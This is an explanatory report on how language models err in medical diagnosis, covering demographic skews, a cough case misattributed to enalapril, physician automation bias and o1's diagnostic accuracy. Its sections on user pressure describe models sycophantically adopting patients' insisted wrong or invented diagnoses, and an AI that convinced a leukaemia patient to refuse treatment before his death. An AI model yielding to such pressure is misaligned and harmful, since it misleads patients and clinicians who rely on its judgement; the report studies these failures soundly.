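If a model used these shares in diagnosis, it would mainly harm patients who don't fit the pattern. For example, a man's symptoms might give him a 20% chance of rheumatoid arthritis. Men make up about 34% of real patients but 3% of GPT-4's, so using the model's figures would divide his odds by 11 and reduce his chance to about 2%. A positive test with a likelihood ratio of 10 would then raise it to only 18%, instead of the correct 71%. For a woman who also starts at 20%, the skewed figures would give 79% after the same test, close to the correct 71%.

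GPT-4's actual diagnoses were much less distorted than this calculation suggests. Zack and colleagues gave it 19 teaching cases, changing only the patient's race or gender. The ranking of the correct diagnosis changed significantly in seven of them. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 put glandular fever first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. In its other answers for these men, it put gonorrhoea first.

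In another case, GPT-4 ranked panic disorder higher for women than for men with the same breathlessness. It still put the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lungs, first for nearly every patient, so the difference might not have affected treatment. For next steps, GPT-4 recommended scans such as CT and MRI 9% less often for Black patients than for white ones, and it rated a heart stress test as highly important for 58% of women and 71% of men with identical symptoms.

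No group of patients did worse across all the cases, and some differences contradicted the usual stereotypes. For example, GPT-4 was more likely to agree that a patient was exaggerating pain when the patient was a white man than when the patient was Black. A skew in the patients a model generates is therefore a reason to test its diagnoses, but it doesn't predict which patients will be misdiagnosed.

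### When a familiar association overrides the case

Some associations are so well known that a model may apply them where they can't be true. The blood pressure drug enalapril belongs to a class of medicines that often cause a dry cough. The physician Peter Farag wrote a short case about a woman with asthma and recent weight gain who had started coughing two months earlier. At a routine visit she forgot to mention the cough, and her doctor prescribed enalapril for high blood pressure. The prompt asked what had triggered the cough and told the model to ask questions until it was confident.

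*The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) reports that all eight models Farag tried in September 2025 named enalapril as the cause without first asking a question. When Farag repeated the test with 13 models in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time and Grok 4.20 was right some of the time. The other 11, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were wrong every time.

The cough started before the first dose of enalapril, so attributing it to the drug was a mistake. In Bayes' theorem, that timing has a likelihood ratio of zero, so the posterior odds that enalapril caused the cough are also zero, however strong the general association is. Some of the models also advised stopping the drug, which would have left the woman's blood pressure untreated and done nothing for the cough.

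This was an informal test of one case, reported by the founder of a health AI company, so it can't show how often models make such errors. Farag's official answer, acid reflux without heartburn, is debatable because asthma could also explain the cough. But a model could have ruled out enalapril without identifying the true cause.

### When the user suggests the answer

Doctors and patients often include their own suspicion in a question. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) added a false opinion to medical exam questions. In one version, other physicians had "ruled out" the correct answer, and in a milder version, they thought it "might not be" correct. The firm wording caused more errors, as did attributing the opinion to experienced physicians. GPT-4o was the most susceptible of the eight models. The small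 open models were less accurate to begin with and changed less.

An experienced colleague's opinion is evidence, so it is reasonable to give it some weight. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, in which the opinion came from a patient. In 1,391 cases, another language model played the patient, first describing the symptoms and then insisting on a diagnosis for three turns. This insistence added no medical information, so it should barely change the odds of that diagnosis.

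On average, the nine models tested adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the correct one. The rate rose to 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed. Some models also accepted diseases that the researchers had made up. Gemma 3 27B did so in half of these conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

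When a patient expressed mild doubt without suggesting an alternative, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations, often to something neither side had suggested before. Some of these changes could have corrected an earlier mistake, so the effect on accuracy is more informative. When the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis that was close to the right one, accuracy on exam-style cases fell by 11 to 32 percentage points. It fell by about 12 points for both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, even though they rarely accepted invented diseases.

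The researchers tested the models with extended reasoning turned off, and a simulated patient may argue differently from a real one. Still, a doctor who wants a second opinion would do better to leave the suspected diagnosis out of the first question.

### Do doctors catch the errors?

A wrong answer does less harm if the doctor rejects it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. One group received correct suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

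| | Correct suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

About 70% of the physicians consulted the AI suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. The physicians didn't catch all the errors, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

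In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw a model's answers with cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, the physicians changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, so some of the improvement may come from having a second look.

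When physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the cited sources supported the model's answer. They kept it in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't assign citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been harder to reject for other reasons. Even so, the result is worrying for associations, because a model can usually find a genuine paper that reports one, though the paper may be about a quite different population.

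Experience may only partly protect clinicians from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions didn't come from a language model, but the experiment shows how strongly supposed computer advice can influence specialists.

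Doctors also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomized 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its answer before or after forming their own opinion.

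These experiments mostly tested wrong answers about individual patients, and a skewed association is harder to spot. A doctor who sees one generated Black patient with sarcoidosis can't tell that 97% of the others are also Black. Each recommendation may look sensible, and the error appears only when someone compares many of them. Zack and colleagues therefore doubt that a doctor reviewing individual cases would notice it.

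### Strong diagnosis with weak probabilities

Language models can still do well at diagnosis. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with hundreds of physicians. On 143 difficult published cases, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis among its possibilities 78.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. That difference could be due to chance, so memorization probably doesn't explain the result.

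The team then used the records of 76 real emergency patients in Boston. Two physicians judged whether each list of diagnoses contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each list.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
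| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

A model can diagnose well and still misjudge how common diseases are, partly because a list of diagnoses only needs to be in the right order. A model that gives pneumonia a probability of 90% and one that gives it 40% will both put it first if they rate every other diagnosis as less likely, but the difference could decide whether a doctor treats at once or orders another test.

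Detailed cases also contain strong evidence. With a combined likelihood ratio of 200, starting estimates of 5% and 15% lead to 91% and 97%, so using the wrong one has little visible effect on the conclusion. A Mass General Brigham study of 21 models fits this explanation. The models received each case in stages and gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses.

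o1 had its largest lead over physicians on arrival at the emergency department, when the record contains the least information and starting estimates should matter most. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that its starting estimates are unreliable. Its associations may be accurate enough to rank diseases even if their strengths are wrong, and it only had to beat physicians, who also misjudge probabilities. On the five cases that Rodman and colleagues had given GPT-4, o1-preview's estimates were only modestly better than GPT-4's overall, though they were much better in the heart case.

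An average can also hide errors in a small group. If 5% of patients don't fit the usual pattern for their disease and a model's accuracy for them drops from 80% to 40%, its overall accuracy falls by only 2 points. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that performance may vary with patient characteristics they didn't examine. They call the emergency study a proof of concept and ask for trials in patient care.

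### Harm to real patients

The most serious case in this research is the death of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic leukaemia, which Manoranjan and colleagues recount from a *New York Times* report. In 2025, an AI system convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment, even after two doctors who had written a study cited by the AI contradicted its account. He eventually relented, but too late, and he died of the cancer.

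The report describes actual harm, but we can't tell from one case how often such harm occurs, and nobody can know how long the man would have lived with earlier treatment. The AI also seems to have failed both by misdescribing research and by reinforcing a belief, so his death isn't clear evidence about false associations in particular.

Experiments have shown separate steps by which a skewed association could harm patients: models generate skewed samples of patients, GPT-4's advice changed when only race and gender changed, and wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy on written cases. These results suggest but do not directly show that a skewed association has led doctors to treat real patients worse. The size of the risk is unknown, because strong evidence from the patient or a doctor who disagrees can stop the error at any stage.

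A more direct experiment would test the effect of a false association instead of a wrong diagnosis. Researchers could give one group of doctors a model that treats rheumatoid arthritis as almost exclusively a women's disease and another group a model with the correct figures, then ask both groups to diagnose a set of patients that includes several men with the disease. The difference between the groups in missed diagnoses among those men would measure how much of the model's error doctors fail to correct.
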